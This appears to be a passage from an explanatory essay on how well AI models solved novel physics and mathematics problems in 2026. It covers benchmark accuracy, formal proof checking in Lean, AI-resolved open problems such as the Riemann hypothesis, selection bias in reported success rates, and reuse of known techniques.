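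Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of change in *PHYRD*. They wrote 63 problems that require deriving a published result, and 43 that change a condition in a published study, so that its original argument may no longer hold. A problem counted as solved only if the model got every part right. The table shows four of the five models tested, all working without tools.

| Model | Published derivations | Changed conditions |
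|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 74% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 65% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 33% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 52% | 19% |

The problems with changed conditions have more parts on average than those in the other set, which makes a complete solution harder, and they cover a different mix of fields. A fall in one model's accuracy therefore does not measure inflation. But every model was tested on the same two sets, and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 6 points while Qwen3.7-Max lost 34. Qwen may have relied more on published derivations, or it may be worse at long problems.

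When the models could use search and algebra software, their calculation errors on the changed problems fell from 123 to 67, but their conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The tools evidently helped with the algebra but not with recognising which parts of the old argument still applied.

### How to check a proof without a record

Someone has to know the right number to grade a numerical answer, but a reader can grade a proof without an answer key by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it.

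A computer can do this too if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean. The author, human or machine, writes every statement in a strict notation, and a small program accepts the proof only if each step follows by a fixed rule from axioms, definitions or theorems already proved. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). The program looks up the definition of "even" as "twice a whole number" and checks the equation using the rules of arithmetic.

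People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "a multiple of four", a valid proof would establish a different theorem from the one intended. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved, in a 199-page paper, that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library.

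Proofs in ordinary language take longer to check. *Even more on AI and math* describes how its writer received an AI proof of an open problem in their own research area and had difficulty seeing the idea behind it. The writer and a colleague used AI to search the proof for faults, partly by trying many examples, and the AI found none. The writer still decided it would be easiest to prove the result personally.

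### Open problems

By late 2026, AI had solved many problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Fewer had been resolved between 1992 and 2025. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models. The hypothesis places all the zeros in question on a single line, so it is much stronger than the October result.

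A model could not have recalled these proofs, because nobody had written them. The training data did contain the conjectures and mathematicians' opinions on whether they were true, but an opinion isn't a proof, and repeating it would sometimes give the wrong answer. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the "unit distance" conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes it as the first historically significant result of its kind.

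For obscure problems, someone may also have published a solution that the people who list open problems missed. That is hard to believe of the problems that mathematicians discuss most.

djbinder found that among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Counterexamples are often easy to check, but these figures don't support the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding them.

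### Attempts that failed

Lists of solved problems don't show how likely a model is to solve the next one, because they leave out the failures. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer of 2026, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

Results that OpenAI published in October 2026 allow a rough estimate of how often its model solved open problems. They cover 372 problems. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000, so it made progress on about 9% of them. The model proved special cases of 27% of the 372 and fully solved 63%, or about 234 problems, which is about 6% of the 4,000.

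This rate depends on how much computing the model uses on each problem. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing on OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt. The theorem about the zeta function came from a different procedure, which presumably used much more computing. Running the model longer on the other problems would probably have solved more of them.

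Both the 6% here and Astra's 98% in TheoPhysEval are success rates on novel claims that someone could settle definitively. The physicists chose problems that known techniques could solve, while people had been unable to solve the mathematical problems. Novelty alone is therefore a poor predictor of a model's accuracy.

Neither rate measures how often a model offers a false proof when it fails. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. But OpenAI had selected these results for publication. For the thousands of problems without a published result, a user would want to know whether the model reported failure or produced a convincing mistake.

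First Proof, a contest run by mathematicians, avoids this selection by fixing the problems in advance. In February 2026 its organisers set ten research questions that they thought were unlikely to be in any training data, and allowed a week for answers. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In a second round in June, 30 mathematicians graded the answers. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of ten problems received a passing grade across four AI systems, so a single system may have solved fewer. With ten problems, the standard error is again about 14 points, and the models that produced the autumn results were newer than those in the contest.

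### Familiar methods in new proofs

A new proof can still rely on methods from the training data. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes an example from the mathematician Roman Sauer. A favourite technique of his replaces a manifold (a space that may be curved and have any number of dimensions) with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. The technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that Sauer considers as different as they could be.

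Sauer calls these solutions deeply creative, and human mathematicians also work largely by reusing a few techniques. The proof about the zeta function seems similar. Leech and colleagues report that the proof introduces one new tool, and that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Research on much smaller tasks suggests how such reuse might arise. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis and colleagues studied two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using influence functions, which were later used to trace answers about research papers to their sources. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents rarely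 contained the answer. The same documents tended to influence many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve problems of that type, for example with a formula or code.

So the models had apparently learned a procedure from many examples that they could apply to new numbers. This evidence is old, comes from easy problems, and covers only a sample of the pretraining documents. Nobody has shown that the proofs of 2026 arose in the same way. If they did, models should do well on new problems whose solutions combine procedures people have written down, and less well on problems that need a procedure nobody has described.

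### Questions that nobody can grade

Experiments, calculations and proofs all eventually show clearly whether a claim is right. According to verifier's law, developers can train models most easily on tasks that can be checked this way, so a model may have had a lot of practice with the type of problem even when the answer is new.

Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a well-defined calculation only late in a project. Before that, someone has to construct a theory, choose a question about it and turn that question into something that can be calculated. A good researcher also gives up on an intractable problem and finds a simpler one that is just as interesting. In the physicists' experience, the agents of 2026 are not good at switching problems like this, and when asked to suggest new ones they concentrate on details that people find dull. The physicists could not quantify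 either weakness, and they acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences.
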